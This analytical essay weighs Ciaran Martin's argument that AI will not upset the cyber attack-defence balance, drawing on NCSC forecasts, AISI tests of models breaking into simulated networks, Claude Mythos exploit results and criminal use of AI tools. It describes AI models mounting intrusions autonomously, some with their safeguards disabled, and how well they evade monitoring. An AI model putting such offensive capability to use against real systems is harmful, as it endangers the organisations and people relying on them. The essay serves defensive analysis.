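# Ciaran Martin on whether AI shifts the balance between cyber attack and defence

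## Why Martin thinks cyber attacks have not been catastrophic

Ciaran Martin is a British professor and former civil servant who set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps the UK defend itself against cyber attacks. He argues that these attacks have done a great deal of harm but have not been catastrophic because three conditions have held. He thinks artificial intelligence (AI) puts the most strain on one of them, the difficulty of mounting a serious attack, but he expects that defenders can keep up. In his essay *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (10 September 2026), he wrote that AI had already given malicious hackers more powerful tools, but that the evidence that they had done damage with them was "incredibly thin".

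Martin spent 23 years in the civil service, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Ciaran Martin*, and led the government's work on cyber security for the last six and a half, according to RUSI's *Professor Ciaran Martin CB*. He founded the NCSC in 2016 and ran it until summer 2020. He is now Professor of Practice at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Martin often criticises the incentives of security vendors, and he has business ties to the industry himself. Profiles titled *Ciaran Martin* from Paladin Capital Group and the University of Texas School of Law listed him in August and September 2026 as a managing director at Paladin, a venture investor in security companies; chair of the security firm CyberCX in the UK; head of a network for security leaders at the training company SANS; and adviser to the firm Red Sift. He had also advised Garrison Technology in June 2025,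 but the Texas profile no longer mentioned it.

Martin's argument concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders of computer systems tend to win at a given level of effort and skill. Suppose a dental clinic's booking software has a flaw, called a vulnerability, that lets an outsider in without a password. A working method of using the flaw to break in is an exploit, and the software maker's update that removes the flaw is a patch. A criminal gang starts by finding out which software the clinic runs and who works there, which is called reconnaissance. It then gets in, either with the exploit or by phishing, which here means sending the receptionist a message that tricks her into giving up her password. Once inside, the gang locks the patient records and demands payment, an attack known as ransomware. If the clinic installed the patch before the gang tried to get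 in, the exploit won't work, though the phishing message still might.

AI can help both attackers and defenders with most of these steps. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls it "dual-use" for that reason, noting that many researchers have warned of a wave of AI-assisted attacks, while others have shown that the models can help detect vulnerabilities faster and automatically write and install patches.

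### The failed predictions and the three conditions

Martin set out his explanation in *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, a June 2025 essay for the Blavatnik School. He starts with predictions that did not come true. In 2010 *The Economist* pictured a Manhattan-like skyline suffering a 9/11-style atrocity, under a headline about cyber war. Leon Panetta, as US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and other leaders gave similar warnings.

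The worst cyber attacks so far came within six weeks in 2017. In May, North Korea released WannaCry, a virus that spread around the world, and in June, Russia launched the NotPetya operation. Together they caused more than $10 billion of economic harm and disrupted critical services in many countries. Martin also mentions the 2021 attack on the US firm Colonial Pipeline as something nobody would want to see repeated. He considers all three attacks serious but not catastrophic. He gives no exact threshold for a catastrophe, but if $10 billion of damage falls below it, he must mean something close to mass death or physical destruction on the scale of a war. Readers who count a very large economic loss as catastrophic have less need to explain why cyber attacks have not been catastrophic.

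He also thinks the warnings did some damage. In an interview that month for Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), he said they made big businesses take notice but were also "a bit infantilising". People who grew up fearing nuclear war knew they could do nothing about it. A company told that cyber attack is the same kind of threat may conclude that the government should deal with it.

Why, then, did the catastrophe not come? Martin gives three conditions, which together make up what he calls the Digital Security Equilibrium:

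1. By and large, people do not leave human safety entirely to computers.
2. Only a small number of highly capable actors hold the most destructive tools, and those actors calculate before they use them.
3. The tools that serve attackers can serve defenders equally well or better.

The first condition limits how many people a successful attack hurts, the second limits the number of serious attempts, and the third limits the share of those attempts that succeed. Martin says that keeping these conditions in place will take sustained effort and good policy over many years. His "equilibrium" does not restore itself after a shock in the way a market price is supposed to.

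It is hard to test an explanation of why something did not happen. Any one of Martin's three conditions might have been enough to prevent a disaster, and the historical record does not show how much each contributed. A fourth possible explanation, which Martin leaves mostly implicit, is that most attackers want money, and a ransomware gang needs a victim who can still pay. The three conditions may still be right, but two decades without a catastrophe support each of them less strongly than it first appears, so it is better to examine them one at a time.

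### Is human safety still out of the computers' hands?

The first condition rests on a distinction between security and safety, which French and Spanish cover with a single word. Martin says aviation security can be poor. Hackers have got into airlines' systems many times, and accidental IT failures have grounded fleets even more often. But aviation safety has been good throughout this century because it depends on much more than computers. His main example is the comprehensive, accidental failure of Britain's air traffic control system in August 2023. Airlines cancelled and diverted huge numbers of flights, but the planes already in the air all landed safely, using backup communications and manual flying. Railways follow the same principle, since trains should stop when the signals fail. Martin concludes that hackers can cause mayhem in transport but not mass casualties.

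The example supports a somewhat narrower claim than that. The 2023 failure was an accident, and the people in charge knew they had lost the system. A deliberate attacker could also target the backups, or could leave the main system running and feed it false data, so that the operators might not know to switch to the fallback. Either would be much harder than knocking a system offline. So part of the protection that Martin credits to the first condition probably comes from the second, because few people have the skill to defeat both a system and its fallback.

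In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, the shorter version of his essay, Martin calls healthcare "the glaring exception" to this pattern, because a network failure can disrupt the scheduling of life-saving operations. Ransomware gangs often attack hospitals. Martin cites a 2023 University of Minnesota study that estimated these attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

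The estimate is uncertain, since nobody can say for sure that an attack caused the death of a patient who was already critically ill. It also covers only one insurance scheme in one country. But it is a reason to be careful with another piece of Martin's evidence, that official statistics in most developed countries tend not to attribute any deaths to cyber attacks. Those statistics would probably not count a patient who died because an operation came too late.

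Hospitals are different because they have no safe way to stop. A train can halt until someone repairs the signals, but a stroke patient cannot wait. The attackers in these cases were also ordinary criminals without the elite tools of the second condition, so that condition did not protect the patients either. Deaths on this scale, spread over six years, are compatible with Martin's claim that there has been no catastrophe, but they indicate where more people would die if attacks became more common.

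Martin wrote in June 2025 that, outside healthcare, keeping the first condition is "a straightforward choice". He found the signs encouraging and gave driverless cars as an example. People were still driving on public roads, although many had predicted a decade earlier that nobody would be by then. Martin's explanation was that societies had taken the time to do the technical work and to win the confidence of experts and the public. He expected autonomous vehicles to replace human-driven ones eventually, but only once they were safer and people felt that they were.

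Driverless cars have advanced considerably since then. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached 14 cities at the start of September 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*; Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). The best figures come from California, where the state regulator publishes data. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year before (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

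Some of what Martin said still holds. Human drivers have not disappeared from the roads, and the caution he praised is still visible. Waymo stopped using California's freeways for more than two months in 2026 and returned to them gradually. When the regulator approved a large expansion in August, the company said it would carry that out slowly too.

But the example no longer shows people declining to entrust their safety to computers, because tens of thousands of passengers a day do so in California. Martin's warning that it would be "crazy" to rely entirely on machines that nobody can override is more relevant. Waymo's remote staff stepped in to help a car 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about 4 times per 100 rides. The comparison with aviation is not very comforting, because this human backup has to reach the car over a network, whereas the pilots of August 2023 were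 in their planes.

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in that quarter, down from 291 in the quarter before, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data, and the count includes any contact, however slight. These are good results for safety in ordinary traffic, but Martin distinguishes safety from security, and the results don't show what would happen if an intruder got into software that the whole fleet shares. On balance, driverless cars now support a weaker version of his point, which is that people are handing their safety to computers slowly and with checks.

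The latest official warning about power, water and other critical systems concerns attackers. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years, and ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) described them as likely by 2028. The NCSC was concerned that years of cheap technology had left old weaknesses for AI to find and exploit. This risk is different from operators putting AI in charge of a power station, and it does not show that the first condition has failed. If the forecast is right, though, the fallbacks will have to withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

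AI agents, models that act on computers over many steps with little human direction, make the "choice" look less simple, because keeping the first condition takes competence as well as good intentions. Ciaran Martin wrote in September 2026 that agents have no vote in a conflict unless humans decide to give them one, and that humans should not. Yet that summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, according to the journalist Alexander Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

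### The other two conditions, and how the three depend on each other

The second condition is that only a few states can carry out the most serious cyber operations. Martin rejects the old comparison between cyber and nuclear weapons, because a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while anyone can carry out a basic cyber operation. Lone young criminals have stolen data and cash and damaged networks. The operations that frighten governments are much harder. His examples are Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, and Russia's attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015, which took years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck. The few states capable of this also tend to hold back. US officials believe that China could launch devastating attacks on American infrastructure but is unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation,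 most likely over Taiwan. In June 2025 Martin called this condition "the most worrying and fraying", because AI lowers the cost and difficulty of attacks.

The third condition starts from the fact that attackers and defenders can use the same code. Martin's example is vulnerability scanning, or searching large parts of the internet for systems with known weaknesses. Attackers scan to find a way in, while defenders scan to warn the owners. The outcome depends on who does it better and whether the owners act on the warning. Security companies also commonly publish their fixes for everyone to use. Martin judged that, up to 2025, this contest had been uneven but "broadly at least neutral", with many defeats for defenders but never a general advantage for attackers. He expects that to continue under AI, provided that governments keep their own specialists and the private security industry thrives.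 The firms he invests in and advises would benefit from a thriving security industry.

Martin explicitly links two of the conditions. He is worried about the second, so he thinks it essential that the third holds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose capable attackers make ten serious attempts a year and defenders stop nine. If cheaper tools raise the number of attempts to fifty, defenders have to stop forty-nine to keep successful attacks at one a year. Their success rate must rise from 90% to 98%, which they will not achieve by only keeping pace with each individual attacker.

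The type of attacker could also change. Martin expects newer actors to lack the restraint of states such as China and Russia. He is particularly concerned about terrorist groups with nihilistic tendencies, which have long wanted powerful cyber weapons but never managed to get them. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter such groups, so defenders would have to stop them by technical means or, when that failed, rely on the first condition to limit injuries. That might be enough in aviation, because a pilot can still land the plane. A hospital has much less to fall back on, so its patients would depend almost entirely on the defenders.

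## Does AI put serious attacks within reach of more people?

Whether a nihilistic group could carry out such an attack depends on the skill, money and time it takes. In his June 2025 essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Martin argued that AI is lowering this barrier to entry by improving some malicious tools, not by creating "magical new weapons". He added that a growing, partly legal market sells damaging tools to people who could not have built them. He feared that these changes together would give reckless groups powerful tools.

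Most of that is hard to dispute. The claim that cheaper attacks will lead to new attackers with powerful tools needs the most support. A model that writes good phishing messages does not replace the years of preparation behind an operation like Stuxnet.

Martin cites Pegasus, spyware from the company NSO Group, as a precedent. He describes it as the kind of tool that normally only the most capable states have, yet it was sold to a wide array of customers, who used it against a wide range of targets. NSO denies selling it improperly, and the US has sanctioned the company under both recent presidents. Pegasus only spies on people, but Martin worries that destructive tools could spread the same way. He thought international efforts, such as the Pall Mall process that Britain and France led in 2024, had done little to prevent this.

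Pegasus shows that a buyer can skip the hard work of building a tool. It is weaker evidence about destructive tools, because many governments will pay for spying year after year, while few customers have a lasting use for software that wrecks power stations. But AI is more worrying than Pegasus in one respect. The US could sanction NSO because it is a company, whereas once a developer has released an open model, anyone can download and run it, and there is no seller to sanction.

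### Novices, established gangs and small groups

People who say that AI lowers the barrier to entry may mean three different things. A novice who could not hack anything before may manage a basic attack. An established gang may send more phishing messages and research more targets with the same staff. Or a small group may be able to do what only a few states can do now. Only the last would directly break Martin's second condition, which concerns the most destructive tools, but the others can still do a lot of harm.

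Suppose a gang spends £1,000 a month on phishing (all the numbers here are invented). Each tailored message costs £10 of somebody's time, so the gang sends 100. One in 50 works, and the two victims lose £20,000 each, or £40,000 in total. If AI cuts the cost of a message to £1, the gang can send 1,000 messages, catch 20 victims and cause £400,000 of losses, using the same technique and messages that are no more convincing than before. Even if people became more wary and only one message in 100 worked, the losses would be £200,000, five times the original figure.

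The gang could also choose different victims. At £10 a message, each success costs it £500, so it would lose money on anyone who would pay less than that. At £1 a message, each success costs £50, so the gang could profit from attacking people with much less to steal.

### What the NCSC predicted, and what has happened since

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, was the first of three official assessments and covered about the next two years. British intelligence analysts give their probability words fixed meanings: "almost certain" is 95% or more, "highly likely" is 80 to 90%, a "realistic possibility" is 40 to 50%, and "unlikely" is 25 to 35%.

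The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, but that attackers would benefit unevenly. It rated the gain, or "uplift", on a scale that runs from minimal to moderate, then plain uplift, then significant:

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
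|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing and similar tricks | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malicious software and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network once inside | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

AI helps novices most with writing and searching. It does not help them move through a network, which an attacker usually has to do before causing serious damage. The NCSC thought it highly likely that only attackers with expertise, resources and good training data would make more sophisticated use of AI. But it saw a realistic possibility that these advantages would matter less as better models spread, and its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

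Martin's essay, published 17 months later, largely agrees with the NCSC assessment. Martin and the NCSC both described AI as improving existing methods and expected better tools to reach more people through criminal and commercial markets. But the NCSC expected the main gains in phishing, reconnaissance and data theft, whereas Martin was most concerned about small, reckless groups with powerful tools. The 2024 table offers little support for that concern.

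Later that year, the NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. That fits the forecast, but the statement is general and comes from the agency that made the forecast.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025, a month before Martin's essay. The agency now thought it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would reach a wider range of states and other groups, although it still expected novices to start "from a low base". It expected the most important development to be AI that helps attackers find and exploit flaws. The time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The agency thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, because skilled people would have to stay involved.

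That last forecast already looks doubtful. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, worked with the NCSC to design a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network followed many good security practices, and the institute planted no flaw for the models to find. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack on this network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two other models in the test, failed every time.

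The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than intended. The result shows that the technical steps of a complex break-in no longer need a skilled human, though not that a model can carry out an advanced attack against an alert opponent. The NCSC had doubted full automation because it thought the technical steps needed a skilled human.

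The NCSC reacted on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards, though defenders could probably detect such attacks. It also expected open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

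The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the period to 2028. The agency also made predictions for that year in its annual review of 3 November. According to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their operations. The NCSC's view of what criminals can do with AI has changed considerably, since ransomware is mainly a criminal business and in 2024 the agency expected AI to give organised crime only a minimal gain in malicious software.

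The NCSC has not changed its view of how AI helps attackers. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), its chapter in the review, describes faster, larger and more efficient operations in pursuit of the same goals. Richard Horne, who now runs the NCSC, expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Ciaran Martin made nearly the same point in 2025.

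It is too early to check the predictions for 2028, but the first signs point in the direction the NCSC expected. At the start of November, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were discovering. Three weeks later, he reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that, according to the NCSC, AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Both statements can be true, because some attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand.

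### What criminals do with AI

In September 2026 Martin wrote that he was "encouraged but not surprised" by *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the defence think tank RUSI. They argue that AI is not yet fundamentally changing cybercrime, because criminals innovate when their profits fall and otherwise stick with what works. They point out that ransomware took off in the late 2010s with techniques that had been around for nearly a decade, after gangs changed their business model. The gangs began to target organisations that could afford large ransoms, divided the work among specialists and collected payment in cryptocurrency.

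On this view, better tools for breaking in make little difference, because gangs already have more potential victims than they can handle. When the Cl0p group used a flaw in the MOVEit software to steal data on more than a thousand victims at once, there were signs that it struggled to manage them all. Similarly, if the invented phishing gang had only enough staff to deal with five victims a month, cheaper messages would raise the losses from £40,000 to £100,000 rather than £400,000.

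AI may loosen that limit too. Lyne and MacColl expect the more important changes to come after the break-in, when a gang has to find something valuable in a mass of stolen files. They cite FulcrumSec, a group that used a language model to search a victim's data for leverage during negotiations. SC Media UK describes a similar analysis service that the Dragonforce gang advertised to other criminals. If such services work well, gangs will be able to handle more victims, and cheaper phishing will then matter.

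The argument also applies only to attackers who want money. A group that wants to do as much damage as possible has no ransoms to negotiate, so a shortage of negotiators would not hold it back. The commentary is good evidence about ransomware gangs but provides little evidence about the terrorists Martin worried about in 2025.

Novices have gained less from AI than many people feared. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports a study, presented by Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh, of criminal forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Sellers on the forums advertised "dark AI", models that they claimed to have built or adapted for crime, but these had little impact. Many aspiring criminals experimented with ChatGPT and Claude, but most lacked the basic technical skills to use them effectively for crime. They mostly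 used the tools for hobby projects and routine administration. Forums may be a poor guide to what skilled criminals do, because those criminals have good reasons not to discuss their work there. The study also ended before the tools that caused most concern in 2026 appeared.

More experienced criminals have done more with AI. One used Claude to automate reconnaissance, help steal passwords, sort through possible targets and draft ransom notes, according to an expert quoted by SC Media UK. Lyne and MacColl mention JADEPUFFER, a ransomware case involving AI agents, but a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and supervised every stage.

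Artex, a free hacking tool released in July 2026, looks more serious. It uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws automatically. In November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors around the world (Alexander Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

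The Commission, the EU's executive, detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported an attack with an AI tool, which press reports identified as Artex. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission caused some of that disruption itself by taking several applications offline as a precaution (Cameron, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, 2026). Investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

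These cases support Martin's 2025 claims about cost and difficulty. The NCSC said that attackers were combining tools like Artex with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, that the attacks were easy to detect and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of them.

None of the cases shows a small group doing what only a few states could do before. Even states can fail at such attacks. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that failed but could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

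### Did Martin change his mind?

In September 2026, Martin called the evidence of damage done by hackers using AI so far "incredibly thin". This is consistent with his worry in June 2025 about who would be able to get powerful tools, because access can widen well before the harm appears. He added that the situation might change, and called models of the class of Claude Mythos a step change. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability.

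But the same essay also makes a claim about access, with a different emphasis from the year before. In 2025 Martin stressed that the barriers were falling. In 2026 he wrote that "considerable barriers of access and cost" still kept malicious hackers from making full use of advanced AI, and he credited the AI companies with releasing their new models carefully. These statements can both be true, because the barriers could still be considerable after falling a long way.

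The claim about barriers now looks weaker than the one about harm. A median cost of $168 for a simulated break-in will not deter many criminals. Careful release still helps, because ordinary customers do not get a model with its safeguards switched off. But the AI Security Institute's reporting suggests that open models are only four to six months behind the leading ones. On present trends, restricting access gives defenders only months to prepare.

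Martin's description of the public evidence of harm as "incredibly thin" was fair when he wrote it. It is too strong after the FBI's warning and the attack on the Commission, although the damage victims have reported is still of a familiar kind and far from catastrophic.

His fear about nihilistic groups is harder to assess. Zero Energy tested whether a model could break into a company's office network. Someone who wants to destroy a power station's equipment must also understand that equipment, get past its safety systems and often stay hidden for months. If AI makes those tasks as easy as the break-in, the second condition will be much less likely to hold, but neither the criminal cases nor the institute's test shows that AI has done this.

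## Does AI help defenders as much as attackers?

If AI makes break-ins easy, Martin's argument depends mostly on his third condition, that attackers' tools can serve defenders at least as well. In June 2025 he was optimistic. Both sides scan for vulnerabilities, and he told Computer Weekly that "by and large, that has to come out in our favour". He also reasoned that stable market economies built the technology and that the attackers are "just cheating with other people's tech".

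Jeremy Fleming, a former director of GCHQ, had said that defenders had the advantage as long as they kept deploying new technology quickly. Martin broadly agreed, though he thought it was too early to tell who was ahead. He was optimistic, but he expected the result to depend on whether companies had good reasons to buy security, and said the attackers would win if companies did not. The owners of vulnerable systems also have to act when someone warns them.

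The economic argument now looks weaker than the argument about scanning. Attackers can use models they didn't build, and 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese company, has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities, according to a guest commentary for RUSI. The argument about scanning needs a closer look, because defenders still have to fix the flaws they find.

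### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

If a criminal is the first to find the flaw in the dental clinic's booking software, he can use it straight away, and the clinic has no patch to install. A researcher who finds it first reports it privately to the software maker, where an engineer checks that the flaw is real, writes a patch, tests that it doesn't break anything else and releases it. The clinic then has to install the patch.

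Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old and new versions of the software and write an exploit that works on everyone who has not updated. Many organisations fail to update before attackers do this. The journalist Alexander Martin reported that, according to the NCSC's 2026 annual review, even hackers with links to states often get in through flaws that the victim could already have patched.

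AI can speed up most of these steps, but it helps least with the last one. Suppose that, before AI, the maker takes 60 days to produce a patch and attackers need another 14 days to write an exploit from it (these numbers are invented). The clinic installs the patch 30 days after its release, when its IT contractor next visits, so it is exposed for 16 days. With AI, the maker needs only 20 days and the attackers only one. The contractor still comes 30 days after the release, so the clinic is exposed for 29 days, even though AI has saved the maker 40 days and the attackers only 13.

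The faster patch does help in another way, because a criminal has 40 fewer days to find the flaw independently before a patch exists. A clinic that updated automatically overnight would get that benefit without being harmed by the faster exploit.

Defenders can't automate work such as patching as freely as attackers can automate attacks, as Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September 2026. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an automated tool can detect when it has succeeded. Defenders often have no such signal, because if nothing bad happens after a change, the change may have worked or there may have been no attack.

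Defenders also make changes to the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can take down the remote access that a company's staff rely on, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon wrote, as Alexander Martin reported, that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's IT and a botched defence that did the same, except that they couldn't reprimand the attacker.

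This argument is convincing for installing patches and responding to intrusions, but less so for finding flaws and writing patches, because the software's maker can do both on a copy, where a test shows whether the exploit still works. Attackers also lose their clear signal when they need to stay hidden, since an AI agent can't easily tell whether anyone has noticed it. Chismon wants defenders to use AI, starting with low-risk jobs such as summarising threat intelligence. But he considers making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy an unsolved problem.

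### Claude Mythos as a test case

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for public release since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser.

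The bigger change was in writing exploits. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned a flaw it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, while Mythos did so 72% of the time. Mythos wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. This helps attackers most directly, but defenders also use exploits to show which flaws are serious enough to fix first.

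Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, scan their systems with Mythos and patch the flaws before they became public. Martin's third condition assumes that both sides have the tools, but in this case the defenders had them first, at least for a while.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also got early access, and described its tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. These exercises test skills one at a time, so AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to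 taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its skill with the equipment remained unknown.

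That month Martin called Mythos "a big deal" but thought it unlikely to end the world. He compared the AISI test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a large fraction of his fellow cyber security professors had expected roughly what they saw. Swire thought Mythos would make it easier to turn known flaws into exploits, but expected far less harm than in the worst-case scenarios.

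The goalkeeper comparison was fair in April, but newer results have weakened it. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that by May a later version of Mythos had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber capabilities of models were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports.

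GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the better-protected network, every time. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. The median time to break in fell quickly, from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

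So models can now beat good security settings. But nobody was watching the network in Zero Energy, and other tests suggest that monitoring matters a lot. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored only 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for Sol, and it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

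If models keep getting better at breaking in without getting better at hiding, defenders who watch their networks will have an advantage. According to Alexander Martin's reporting, the NCSC found the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 easy to detect, but warned that this might change if future tools focus more on stealth.

### How many of the flaws have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic has also used Mythos and other Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reports them to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

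| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws in the reports, or about 12%. People are the bottleneck. Outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of what the models found, and Anthropic says this checking limits how many flaws it can report. It sent 3,225 of the reports without the outside check, which saves it time but leaves maintainers to weed out the false alarms.

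The 12% may be low partly because fixes take time. Suppose Anthropic sends 400 reports a month and maintainers fix every flaw six months later. After seven months they will have received 2,800 reports and fixed 400 flaws, or 14%, although they will eventually fix them all. In reality, some reports are probably mistaken, and maintainers may decide that some real flaws are not worth fixing, so the share would not reach 100% even with unlimited time.

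Comparisons over time are also tricky. In April, about 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found had patches. The closest figure for November is 1.7%, or 629 patches for 37,966 possible flaws. The 12% figure for November isn't comparable with April's because it covers only the flaws that Anthropic reported. Even the comparison between 1% and 1.7% is imperfect, because nobody has checked most of the 37,966, but it suggests that fixing has not caught up much with finding.

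The count also leaves out whether patches have been installed, which matters most to the dental clinic. A patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. The figures don't show whether attackers have used any of the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known patch. As long as only Anthropic and the maintainer know about a flaw, it is no more dangerous than before. But open models are four to six months behind the best ones, so other people will probably find many of the same flaws, and the maintainers have to patch them first.

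### Will there be a "vulnpocalypse"?

Some security experts feared a "vulnpocalypse", a wave of attacks after AI had found flaws but before defenders had fixed them. Martin wrote in September 2026 that there was increasing reason to believe it would not happen. He cited the security company Root Evidence, which had found that it was not showing up in the data. He also mentioned complaints about "vulnerability slop", meaning bugs found by AI that "don't matter a jot" but that security teams feel obliged to fix.

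The view that most flaws don't matter much to attackers has good support. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, highlighted research on 253,912 published vulnerabilities. Researchers could confirm that attackers had exploited 3,769 of them, or about 1.5%. At that rate, attackers would use only about 66 of Anthropic's 4,458 unpatched flaws.

But that rate may not last. Attackers may have ignored the other 98.5% because those flaws were useless to them. If so, Martin is right and finding thousands more will change little. Or they may have ignored many of them because writing an exploit took an expert several weeks. If so, the rate should rise as models take over the work, and the jump from 1% to 72% on Firefox is a reason to worry. The research on past attacks doesn't show which explanation is right. The rate may also be higher among the flaws Anthropic gives priority to, because they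 are severe and attackers are more likely to want them.

People who disagree about the vulnpocalypse often rely on different measurements. Martin relies mainly on attacks, the available measure closest to actual harm. But evidence from attacks comes late, and victims may not notice an attack or may keep quiet about it.

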